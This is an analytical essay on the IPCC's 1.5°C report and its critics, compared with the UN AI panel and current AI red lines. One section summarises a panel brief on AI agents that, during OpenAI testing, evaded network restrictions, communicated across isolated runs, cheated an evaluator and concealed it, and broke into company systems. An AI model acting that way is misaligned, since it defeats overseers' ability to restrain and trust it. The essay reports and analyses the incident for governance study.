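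Asayama and colleagues accept that a deadline can create urgency, but they think it is dangerous for several reasons. Politicians facing a deadline may look for ways to extend it, for example by permitting an overshoot and judging success when temperatures come back down. They might also turn to solar geoengineering, which cools the planet by reflecting sunlight. That would postpone the deadline without cutting emissions, and someone would later have to remove the carbon. A declared emergency can serve as an excuse for authoritarian government. A policy that meets the limit may also be unjust in ways that nobody has time to discuss.

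Most of these are predictions. For the first, they cite psychological research in which people short of time or money borrow too much of it, but they give little evidence that climate deadlines have had this effect on governments.

They have better grounds for their warning that missed deadlines make people cynical. In 2017 seven well-known figures in climate policy wrote in *Nature* that the Paris goals would become almost unattainable if emissions did not fall after 2020. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) returned to that essay just after its deadline had passed and asked what anyone was supposed to do now. Opponents of climate policy were criticizing such deadlines earlier. Within about a week of the 1.5°C report, National Review, a conservative American magazine, wrote that when predictions of doom fail, campaigners "change the deadline and try again". The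 Weekly Sift's *The Media is Failing Us on Climate Change* (2018), which quotes the passage, blamed the press for a framing that made scientists sound like villains issuing an ultimatum.

Some people who wanted drastic action also disliked the coverage. The Nation's *Apocalyptic Climate Reporting Completely Misses the Point* criticized the press for amplifying doom and missing how much people could still do. A threat with a deadline can frighten readers into acting, but it can also persuade them that they can't change the outcome.

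The IPCC did not write the "twelve years" headlines, and Myles Allen, who had helped to draft the summary, published an article in 2019 telling protesters to be wary of that rhetoric. Asayama and colleagues cite the article but maintain that the IPCC and most climate scientists appeared to endorse the deadline by staying silent. That seems too strong, because an organisation that answered every bad headline would have little time for other work, and people don't usually take its silence for agreement. This headline was unusual, though, because so many people were making decisions based on it.

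### What the critics would have the IPCC do

Asayama and colleagues want the IPCC to challenge the twelve-year deadline openly, though they expect that activists would accuse it of becoming too political. The IPCC could say that it did not find that the world has twelve years left. That would describe the contents of a report without saying what governments should do, so the neutrality rule gives no good reason to refuse. Of all the critics' proposals, this is the easiest to adopt.

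Lidskog and Sundqvist ask for much more. They want the IPCC to admit that it has a political role and to assess which policies could work in which countries, "which in fact means to give policy advice", though they don't want it to tell governments what to do. They argue that under the Paris Agreement each country writes its own pledge, so it needs to know more about its own options than about global averages. They also cite David Victor, a political scientist and former IPCC author, who thinks the IPCC has become largely irrelevant to climate policy by seeking consensus and avoiding controversy.

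The IPCC would find it difficult to evaluate governments' policies because it belongs to those governments. In Incheon, they fought over a sentence that only compared their pledges with a limit they had adopted. Lidskog and Sundqvist concede that few governments would welcome an international panel evaluating their policies. A government that disliked the evaluation could block the summary, stop nominating authors or leave the IPCC.

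The IPCC also had a more political role in its first round of work, between 1988 and 1990, when it discussed what a climate treaty might contain and served as the main forum for early negotiations. Beck and Mahony write that this role ended because IPCC representatives feared for the panel's scientific credibility, and developing countries worried that such close work between scientists and negotiators would leave countries with fewer scientists with less influence. In 1990 the IPCC stopped making policy recommendations, and the negotiations moved to a separate committee. The neutrality rule therefore protects poorer countries as well as scientists, and anyone who wants to relax it needs to offer those countries something in return.

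Lahn warns that trust can be lost quickly. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures showing how much developed countries as a group would have to cut their emissions to meet the 2°C limit. Negotiators in Bali found it useful and named it the Bali Box. Then the scientists behind it published similar figures for developing countries. Critics attacked these as unfair, and the original box lost much of its authority. The new figures were still conditional, but they were closer to the question of who should do what.

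Supporters of open advice could answer that neutrality doesn't prevent such attacks. Beck and Mahony's *The IPCC and the new map of science and politics* describes how both sides in these disputes appeal to scientific objectivity. Authors can dismiss a government's objection as political, and a government can accuse authors of straying into values, as Saudi Arabia did over the pledges. That accusation would lose some force if the IPCC admitted that its work involves value judgements. But the admission would also give governments an easy reason to ignore findings that have little to do with values. In Incheon, the authors would have found it harder to defend the finding on pledges if governments had seen them as one more party with an opinion.

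Beck and Mahony's own proposal, "responsible assessment", is easier to reconcile with government consent. The IPCC would set out the assumptions behind the pathways, use more social research, and examine how a technology would affect land, food and human rights in the places where companies would build it. It would also involve more of the public in deciding which futures to study. The 1.5°C report went some way towards this when it divided feasibility into six kinds. The models need more work. *Climate futures require politics*, by Leininger, Buhaug and colleagues, points out that the standard storylines about society still have no quantitative treatment of political development. According to PreventionWeb's *Climate futures require politics*, an IPCC workshop has recommended bringing in political scientists. These changes would take time and authors, both of which were already scarce in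 2018.

Another remedy is for the IPCC to distance itself from the climate convention. Negotiators who cannot settle a dispute are tempted to commission a report, as they may have been in Paris. The IPCC could give such requests less priority and do more for other audiences. It could also answer the convention with short technical papers, or cover a contested option within a broader report. For example, it could discuss solar geoengineering as one of several possibilities in a report on overshoot, since a special report on geoengineering would make that option look important.

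The IPCC would find it hard in practice to turn requests down, because the governments refusing would largely be the ones that had asked. Refusing would also be a political act. If the IPCC had declined to study 1.5°C in 2016, scientists would still have known most about the 2°C limit, and the island states would have had to keep arguing without the evidence. Meinshausen and Hare had made the same point about the 2.6 pathway nine years earlier.

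The IPCC could have avoided this problem by accepting the invitation and assessing 1.5°C, 2°C and 3°C in equal detail. That would have answered the islands' question without making 1.5°C the only alternative to 2°C, but governments had preferred a narrower comparison.

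## Where the two views part and what the record shows

The IPCC and its critics agree that governments chose the 1.5°C limit and that the approved summary does not recommend it. They disagree about how the governments' request for the report affected its findings, climate policy, people's sense of what was possible, and the IPCC itself. Eight years after the report came out, there is a fair amount of evidence on all four.

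### Did comparing two temperatures shape the findings?

Estimates of the damage at 1.5°C and at 2°C show the difference between the two, but they don't show how damage changes between those temperatures or above 2°C. The harm might build up evenly, or most of it might come in a jump at 1.7°C. The facilitators of the expert dialogue had raised this problem in 2015, and apart from the diagram of risk levels, the 1.5°C report did little to solve it.

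Some of the missing information already existed. According to the approved summary, 6% of insect species would lose more than half their range at 1.5°C, and 18% would at 2°C. Warren and colleagues, who produced those figures, had also calculated a figure of 49% at about 3.2°C, roughly the warming they expected under the pledges of the time. The share rises by 12 percentage points between 1.5°C and 2°C, then by 31 points over the next 1.2 degrees, or about 13 points per half degree. Together, the three figures suggest a fairly steady increase, but a reader who sees only the first two might take 2°C for a threshold beyond which losses rise abruptly.

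The IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023, covered a much wider range of warming. The International Court of Justice later summarised it in an opinion published by the United Nations, noting that its scenarios end the century between 1.4°C and 4.4°C. The results for heat look much like those for insects. A hot spell that came once in fifty years before industrialisation would come about 9 times in fifty years at 1.5°C, 14 times at 2°C and 39 times at 4°C. Going from 1.5°C to 2°C adds about five hot spells per fifty years, and each further half-degree up to 4°C adds about six on average.

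The IPCC's defenders are right about the comparison's accuracy, because the differences found in 2018 remained when researchers looked at more temperatures. But the critics are right about the impression it gave. The half-degree between 1.5°C and 2°C is about as harmful as the next half-degree, and the summary described only the first in detail.

The IPCC also continued to compare 1.5°C with 2°C after the 2018 report. In 2023 it wrote, with very high confidence, that risks escalate with every increment of warming. It then reported that risks at 1.5°C are higher than today's and that those at 2°C are higher still.

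The most serious omission was 3°C, because the pledges were leading there. The simulations used for time sampling ran well past 3°C, so the report could have included heat and rain at that level with little extra work. Fish catches and crops would have been harder to add because there were so few studies. For those subjects, researchers could settle whether the step from 1.5°C to 2°C still stands out by running the same models at five or six temperatures.

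### Who made 1.5°C the working limit?

The idea of net zero is older than the 1.5°C report. Governments aimed in the Paris Agreement to balance emissions and removals in the second half of the century, and Sweden passed a law in 2017 to reach net zero by 2045.

The report gave countries a net-zero date to copy. A week after it appeared, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to tighten the national target, then an 80% cut by 2050. They recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament wrote that into law in June 2019. China later chose 2060, and India chose 2070, which was the report's global date for 2°C. But a global date allows poorer countries to reach net zero later than others, so India's target need not mean that it had rejected 1.5°C.

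Governments went further at the Conference of the Parties in Glasgow in November 2021. In the *Glasgow Climate Pact* (2021), they recognised that the impacts of climate change would be "much lower" at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and resolved to pursue efforts to stay within the lower limit. The pact states that this requires cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reaching net zero around mid-century.

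Those are the main figures from the 1.5°C report, but the pact's passages on science and mitigation do not mention it. Governments instead welcomed a newer volume, the sixth assessment's report on physical science. The four countries that had refused to welcome the 1.5°C report in Katowice could therefore accept its figures three years later without naming it. (The United States had also changed its president.)

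The pact's wording fits the IPCC's account of its role rather well, because one paragraph contains the choice, which belongs to governments, and the next contains the conditional finding. The pact also shows how little governments had done about either, since they noted in it "with serious concern" that their pledges would leave greenhouse gas emissions 13.7% above the 2010 level in 2030.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave its opinion on what international law requires of states on climate change. All 15 judges agreed on the opinion, which does not bind governments, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* explains. They wrote that 1.5°C "has become the scientifically based consensus target" and treated it as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. They also held that countries do not have full discretion over their pledges, which must together be capable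 of meeting that goal. This obligation is much stronger than what "pursuing efforts" had seemed to require in Paris.

The Court's phrase refers to both science and consensus, but its legal argument rests on consensus. Later agreements between the parties to a treaty can settle how to interpret it. The judges counted the Glasgow pact and a decision from the 2023 COP in Dubai as agreements of this kind. If governments had resolved in Glasgow to aim for 1.7°C, the same reasoning would have led the Court to 1.7°C. The judges added that their interpretation was consistent with the treaty's reference to the best available science.

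They relied mainly on the IPCC for the science, and quoted the 1.5°C report's finding that warming of 1.5°C is "not considered 'safe' for most nations, communities, ecosystems and sectors". The sentence comes from the chapter on sustainable development, which governments had accepted without going through it line by line. The finding is also odd support for a 1.5°C limit, since it arguably calls for a lower one.

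Politicians therefore chose the 1.5°C limit in Paris and again in Glasgow. The IPCC supplied the dates and percentages that officials needed to turn it into targets. Without them, the limit might have remained an aspiration, as it was in 2015. The drafting history of the Glasgow pact could show how much the report mattered, particularly who proposed the two paragraphs, what evidence they cited, and whether anyone suggested adding the equivalent figures for 2°C.

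### Did the pathways make the limit look easier than it was?

Every October or November, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the world's emissions with its climate goals. Its 2026 assessment, described in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), concluded that the opportunity to meet 1.5°C without overshoot has "been lost". The gap between the pathways of 2018 and the situation now is large:

| | 1.5°C report, pathways with little or no overshoot | UNEP's 2026 assessment |
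| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly greenhouse gas emissions | 25–30 billion tonnes in 2030 | 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025 |
| Peak warming | About 1.6°C or less | 1.7–1.8°C at best |
| Cuts needed | About 45% in carbon dioxide by 2030, from 2010 | 18% in all greenhouse gases by 2030 and 45% by 2035, from 2025 |
| Emissions in 2030 if countries keep their pledges | 52–58 billion tonnes | About 54–55 billion tonnes |

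The last figure is calculated from UNEP's estimate that current pledges would cut emissions by 5–8% between 2025 and 2030. UNEP and the IPCC weight methane and other gases slightly differently, so the two columns are not exactly comparable, but the pledges for 2030 have clearly not improved much in eight years. But emissions have grown more slowly since 2016, by 0.8% a year compared with 1.7% between 1990 and 2015.

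Warming has continued roughly as the IPCC expected. Long-term warming is now about 1.4°C, according to Al-Monitor (2026), and UNEP expects it to pass 1.5°C within a few years. That would be at the early end of the range the IPCC gave in 2018, 2030 to 2052, or slightly before it.

Single years are already close to 1.5°C or above it. The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the average for January to September 2026 at about 1.47°C. *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026) reports that, with a very strong El Niño adding heat, the EU's Copernicus climate service gave a chance of more than 99% that the whole year would exceed 1.5°C. That would make 2026 the second calendar year to do so, after 2024.

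None of this refutes the pathways, which described what meeting the limit would take. The finding on pledges that Saudi Arabia and Egypt fought over in Incheon has held up well, and UNEP has reached the same conclusion four years before 2030. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) blames the breach on governments' repeated failure to cut emissions, which implies that they could have met the limit.

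But the failure doesn't prove that the route existed either. A model in which every country starts cooperating in 2020 may describe something that was never politically possible. The models also erred in the other direction by underestimating some technologies. Renewable electricity capacity has grown three times faster than anticipated since the Paris Agreement, according to IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). If emissions still haven't fallen, the slow pace at which governments and companies gave up fossil fuels was probably a bigger obstacle than a shortage of clean technology, and the models represent that pace poorly.

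The critics' case is strongest on carbon removal. Of the four illustrative pathways in the summary, only P4 allowed emissions to stay high until 2030, and in that respect the world has followed it. P4 then relied on energy crops to remove an average of about 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In the early 2020s, newer removal methods, including energy crops, together removed only about a million tonnes a year.

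A UNEP report on overshoot, published in September 2026, is much more cautious about carbon removal than P4. Argus Media quotes it as finding that even an optimistic expansion of removal is unlikely to lower the temperature by more than "a few tenths of a degree this century". PBS reported that planting trees could contribute a tenth of a degree at most, and that some outside scientists considered the newer methods unreliable and expensive. According to the UNEP report, removal could credibly bring the world back below 1.5°C only if warming peaked well below 2°C.

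By the 2018 figures, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide cause about 0.45°C of warming. If removing them has the opposite effect, going from 1.8°C back to 1.5°C by removal alone would take roughly 670 billion tonnes, or about sixteen years of emissions at the 2017 rate. UNEP's best case now involves an overshoot of 0.2–0.3°C, which Allen and colleagues had warned might be too large to reverse. That case has only about an even chance of bringing warming back to 1.5°C by 2100.

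UNEP's head, Inger Andersen, told journalists in September 2026 that 1.5°C "is still the goal", but that the world now had to approach it "from above". Asayama and colleagues had predicted this kind of response to a missed deadline. She had little alternative, short of abandoning the limit or denying the evidence. Still, a limit that the world can exceed for decades and keep pursuing is different from the one the islands asked for. Ice sheets and coral reefs lost during that time may not recover when the temperature falls back to 1.5°C.

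A minister who is told that the goal still stands may also feel less pressure to act this year. That would be a mistake, because by UNEP's figures every five years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

Except for P4, which was weak, the pathways gave a sound account of what the limit required. Emissions data can't show whether they misled readers, but an experiment might. Researchers could give one group of officials the four pathways as the summary presents them, and give another group the same pathways along with the number of model runs that failed to find a solution. If the second group thought limiting warming to 1.5°C was much less likely than the first group did, the critics would have a good case that the presentation had misled people.

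### Did the commission damage the IPCC?

Governments had passed difficult negotiating questions to the IPCC before. The special report on land use, published in 2000, is the clearest example of what can go wrong. Negotiators asked for it because the Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries credit for forests without defining terms such as "reforestation".

Much depended on the definitions. Suppose a timber company fells a forest and replants it. If the replanting counts as reforestation and the felling doesn't count, the country earns credit for a forest no bigger than before. The United States and several other industrial countries wanted flexible definitions and broad accounting, while the European Union and many developing countries wanted strict rules.

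The IPCC's chair, Robert Watson, took charge of the report himself and set up a steering committee with members from all three working groups, but this didn't keep politics out. Fogel (2005) found that government delegates tried at every stage to steer the terms of reference or the findings towards their own positions. All sides accused the report's writers of prescribing policy. The session to approve the summary was nearly as contentious as the treaty negotiations, and in effect became another round of them.

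The 2005 report on carbon capture also began with a request from the climate convention, but it went very differently. Bert Metz, who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, saw that the technique was already dividing people and brought supporters and critics together to assess it. Both sides could then argue from the same facts. This probably also helped make carbon capture respectable, because critics who had helped write the standard work on it couldn't easily claim that it didn't deserve serious attention.

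The two cases suggest that a request from negotiators does not determine what happens to the IPCC. The 2000 report assessed definitions that would change how many tonnes each country had to cut, so every government had a reason to interfere. The 2005 report assessed an extra option, which took nothing away from anyone. The 1.5°C report resembled both. It made a contested limit more acceptable, as the 2005 report had done for carbon capture, but governments fought over its finding on their own pledges. That fight was milder than the one in 2000, and the finding stayed in the report.

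The IPCC would still have faced criticism if it had declined the convention's requests. Germany proposed the IPCC's 2011 report on renewable energy, and critics soon attacked the report because a lead author worked for Greenpeace. They alleged that he had given undue prominence to an optimistic scenario, which the IPCC denied.

There is little sign that the 1.5°C report lowered the IPCC's standing among governments. In 2025 the Court recorded that the participants in its proceedings, including Saudi Arabia and the United States, agreed that IPCC reports were the best available science on climate change. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave the IPCC, but it left dozens of other international organisations at the same time, so the 1.5°C report is unlikely to have been the reason.

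IPCC experts seem to have kept their confidence too. *Science for transformative change* (2024) draws on interviews with 18 of them in 2020, when the disputes in Incheon and Katowice were still recent. They thought the IPCC had largely succeeded in influencing policy. One placed the consensus between governments on its summaries "somewhere on the spectrum from remarkable to miraculous". But the sample was small, and only three of the 18 came from the Global South. About 60 experts were invited, and those disillusioned with the process may have been less inclined to accept.

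The success of the 1.5°C report also led scientists, campaigners and officials to call for new special reports on tipping points, loss and damage, carbon removal and solar geoengineering. When the IPCC planned its current cycle, the seventh, the topics governments proposed most often were tipping points, adaptation, and loss and damage. The Bureau even offered the option of replacing the three large working-group volumes with a series of special reports.

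In January 2024 governments turned almost all of this down. They kept the three volumes and added no special report beyond the one on cities, which they had promised in 2016. Many countries wanted a second special report, but others objected, citing the workload, and because the IPCC decides by consensus, their objections were enough to block it. A critic might see the decision as a sign that governments had learned to fear reports like the one on 1.5°C, though that was not the reason they gave.

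A government that disliked the subject of loss and damage could also have cited workload to avoid mentioning the subject. The public positions of the countries that objected would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the objectors were mostly countries with few scientists to spare, workload is the more likely explanation. If they were mostly the countries that had fought the 1.5°C report, the commission for that report did deprive the IPCC of the chance to answer the next question of that kind.

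## The AI panels that exist and the red lines governments have drawn

Governments could commission the 1.5°C report because they had already written a limit into a treaty and had a panel that regularly took their requests. Since 2023, they have set up two international scientific assessments of AI. They have also set limits on AI, but as of December 2026 most of these apply in only one region, bind only a few companies, or are not binding.

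### How the UN AI panel works

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI panel) in August 2025, when it adopted the four-page resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in an annual report, which has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The IPCC describes its own role in almost the same words. The panel may also publish short thematic briefs. Military uses of AI are outside its remit.

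Anyone could apply to join the panel, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The Secretary-General picked 40 of them for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all members must disclose conflicts of interest.

The consensus of August 2025 did not hold when the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reported a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine supported the panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Two of the 40 members are American, although their government voted against the list.

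The biggest difference between the UN AI panel and the IPCC is that governments do not approve the AI panel's text. Delegates approve IPCC summaries line by line, while the United Nations states that the AI panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". This makes the AI panel much faster. IPCC reports take years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, because governments, appointed leaders and experts have separate roles, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The UN AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published a report on 1 July.

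The drawback is that a government can easily dismiss anything it dislikes in what the UN AI panel writes, without contradicting anything its own delegates have agreed to. In Incheon, by contrast, Saudi Arabia fought over the finding on national pledges because it would have to accept the approved wording afterwards.

In Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, a critic objects that nobody has explained what keeps the panel independent of industry or of states. States appointed the members, and the panel times its reports for a meeting of governments. The complaint about states would apply at least as strongly to the IPCC. The complaint about industry is harder to answer, because the resolution requires members to declare their interests but does not stop employees of AI companies from serving, and some members come from the private sector.

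### Can governments ask it a question?

The resolution gives neither the General Assembly nor the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a procedure for commissioning a report on a set question. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, at which the panel presents its annual report. Two co-chairs choose the Dialogue's main topics and write its summary. The panel decides what its briefs will cover, since it issues them "as it deems necessary".

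The Assembly created the panel by resolution and could presumably still pass another one asking it to study a particular limit. The panel has said it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Even the parties to the climate convention could only invite the IPCC to write the 1.5°C report, so the legal difference between the two cases is small.

The larger difference is practical, because the IPCC had an established routine for dealing with an invitation and the UN AI panel has none. The panel also has few resources, because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and left the rest to voluntary donations. The 1.5°C report had more than 200 authors, review editors and other contributors, over five times the panel's membership.

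A request is most likely to come in 2027. The second Dialogue will be held in New York that May, and its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement on digital cooperation that called for both the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel continues.

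An earlier proposal, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), suggested an advisory council to approve the panel's reports and a working group whose tasks could include providing "possible thresholds for evaluating capabilities and risk". The Assembly adopted neither idea. If it had, the experts might have proposed the limits themselves, which the IPCC has always avoided.

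### The report of July 2026

The first report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) covers seven domains, from the economy to child safety, in fewer than 50 pages of text with more than 380 references. Its main conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it. Policymakers therefore face what the panel calls an "evidence dilemma", in which they must either act before they have evidence or wait for it and risk being too late.

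The panel stated its uncertainty unevenly, but did so well on economic growth. It gave forecasts ranging from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all tasks. It explained that the forecasters make different assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI and what new work appears. It also listed subjects on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including jobs and the risk that AI helps someone create a pandemic.

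The panel reported that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision) can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Doubling every seven months makes the tasks about 3.3 times as long after one year and 11 times as long after two, while doubling every four months makes them 8 and 64 times as long. It added that if this rate holds, agents will soon do work that takes people days or weeks. This is a conditional finding of the kind the IPCC produces.

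The panel wrote only that the risk of loss of control "grows significantly" as systems get more freedom to act. The panel has no equivalent of the IPCC's calibrated terms, so a reader can't tell whether this is a well-established result or the members' best guess. The members affirmed a "broad consensus" on the report as a whole, but none had to endorse every point.

The panel did not assess any red lines, meaning absolute limits on what AI systems may do or on how people may build or use them. It came closest when it wrote that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. This describes some of the ban's drawbacks but none of its benefits. A proper assessment would also have to estimate how much harm the ban would prevent, and compare the ban with a milder measure, such as an age check on certain features.

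The UN AI panel's report is also more prescriptive than its mandate suggests. The approved summary of the IPCC's 1.5°C report gave governments no instructions. The UN AI panel, by contrast, wrote that agentic AI "demands action" and that the "most urgent governance shift required" is to regulate the design of persuasive systems instead of moderating their output. It also wanted rules on liability and oversight to ensure that "we, as a society" do not build systems with a potential for catastrophic harm, which is close to proposing a red line. The panel needed only its own members to agree to these sentences, whereas in Incheon somebody would have objected to each of them.

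### Whether a definition can be neutral

One criticism of the report concerns its definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that in trying to be neutral, the panel did exactly what its mandate told it to avoid, which was politics. He compares four official definitions and follows what happens in them to the people who build the systems:

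| Definition | Wording about objectives and design |
| --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | Objectives are "human-defined", and systems are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", and "designed to operate" has gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", and "designed to operate" is back |
| UN AI panel, 2026 | Neither objectives nor design appear, and systems "perceive, learn and act" |

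The last definition doesn't mention humans. Salvaggio thinks that policies based on it will overlook the developers too, and that describing data as "experience" encourages readers to see AI as a kind of person. He connects this with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel and has warned that AI might escape human control. He thinks such warnings suit the industry because they draw attention to what the system can do and away from who built it to do that.

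Some of the changes are technically defensible. A modern model acquires most of its aims in training, without anyone writing them down, so calling its objectives "human-defined" would be misleading. The panel also considered the role of companies. Salvaggio himself quotes its finding that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm, and elsewhere the panel reported that private firms decide what safeguards to use and when to release a model.

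But he is right that the definition was a choice, and such choices matter more once someone wants to set a red line. "No AI system may copy itself without permission" and "no company may release a system that can copy itself" forbid different things, and only under the second would a court know whom to fine. The IPCC faced the same problem in 2000, when the meaning of "reforestation" determined how much credit countries would get for their forests.

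### The September brief on losing control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief examines one incident in detail. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around network restrictions and communicated between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

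The panel relied on both companies' disclosures, an investigation by METR, an independent research organisation, and wider research. It defined loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably steer, restrain or shut down an autonomous AI system. It separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents, and gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) did not treat this uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

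This was a more careful treatment of uncertainty than the July report's. Saying that nobody can estimate a probability is more useful than saying that a risk is growing "significantly", and it doesn't imply that the probability is low. The panel also kept closer to its mandate, making no recommendations and describing methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. In its press release, though, it announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The IPCC's press release had also been less guarded than its report.

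In its brief, the panel studied an event and what might follow from it. Nobody had given the panel a limit to compare these with, so the brief does not assess one.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, question why the panel chose to examine this incident first and presented it mainly as a problem of AI agents. In their view, the agents did what anyone would expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, and the failure was OpenAI's. They also object to the panel's statement that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely. They argue that companies are liable for the damage they cause whatever the odds of extinction, so governments can act without settling that debate.

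The two accounts are easier to reconcile than Tucker and colleagues suggest. In its press release, the UN AI panel called neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation" of the incident, and its brief discusses liability, the difficulty of proving who caused a loss, and the possibility that a loss might be too large for one firm to pay. But the panel chose the incident itself, so it cannot explain its choice of subject by saying that governments had told it to study it, as the IPCC could with 1.5°C.

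### The International AI Safety Report

The other international assessment is older and narrower. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to support a shared scientific report on the risks and capabilities of the most advanced AI. Bengio chairs this one too. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Governments nominate experts to advise on the report, but the chair is responsible for its content. The UK government, which organised the work, states that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the first edition.

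The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February 2026. It assesses what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available safeguards work, but does not recommend policies. It reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and describes how these frameworks work without assessing whether the companies set their limits in the right place.

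The UN AI panel has a wider remit than the *International AI Safety Report*, including schools, farming and the economy, and has members from every region. But on the most dangerous risks, the two are not really independent. The panel took the "evidence dilemma" from the report and cites the report repeatedly on deception, safety testing and the weakness of current rules. If both reach the same conclusion on these risks, it should not count as two independent scientific bodies agreeing.

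### Bans that courts can enforce

The clearest red lines with legal force are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. When the EU adopted the Act in 2024, the article listed eight forbidden practices, and the bans took effect in February 2025. They include:

- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment
- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
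- inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from their profile or personality

A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But some of the bans have exceptions. For example, the police may use live facial recognition in public places, but only to look for a missing person, prevent a terrorist attack or search for a suspect in certain serious crimes.

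All eight bans concern what people do with AI. They don't address AI systems that developers can't control, and would probably not have covered the incident at OpenAI. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident likely falls outside the Act's reporting rules because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption also applies to the bans, so a developer could build and test in its own laboratory a system that it could never lawfully sell.

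The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires countries that join to assess whether certain uses of AI call for a ban or a moratorium, but it does not list any bans itself.

### What states have declared together

The declaration backed by the most governments is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, when the United States was not a member. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The recommendation isn't legally binding, and it doesn't define "mass surveillance", which allowed governments that watch their citizens closely to vote for it.

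Governments came closer to naming limits on dangerous capabilities in Seoul in May 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said AI systems could pose severe risks if they could give real help to someone who wants to make chemical or biological weapons, or evade human oversight, for instance by copying themselves without permission. China did not sign their statement. The ministers intended to work out thresholds for such risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain did not sign it.

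Some of the best-known red lines are military. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. States have also argued for years about a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The UN AI panel could not assess any of these lines, because its founding resolution limits it to civilian AI.

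The first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, created no commitments. The resolution provides for discussion and a co-chairs' summary, and the United Nations says the Dialogue is not a regulatory or enforcement body.

### Limits that companies set for themselves

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company Zhipu, also each promised in Seoul to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

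Such a threshold usually works differently from a red line. Suppose a company's threshold is the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. When a new model reaches that point, the company has to add protections, such as filters that block dangerous questions. It may then go ahead with the model, so the promise amounts to a ban only when the protections fail.

Companies do sometimes act on these limits. The UN AI panel described how developers had offered models that are especially good at finding software flaws only to selected organisations. But it pointed out that developers define the thresholds themselves, with no standard test or outside verification. Developers can also change them. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable as a business decision,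 but odd for a limit that nobody is supposed to cross.

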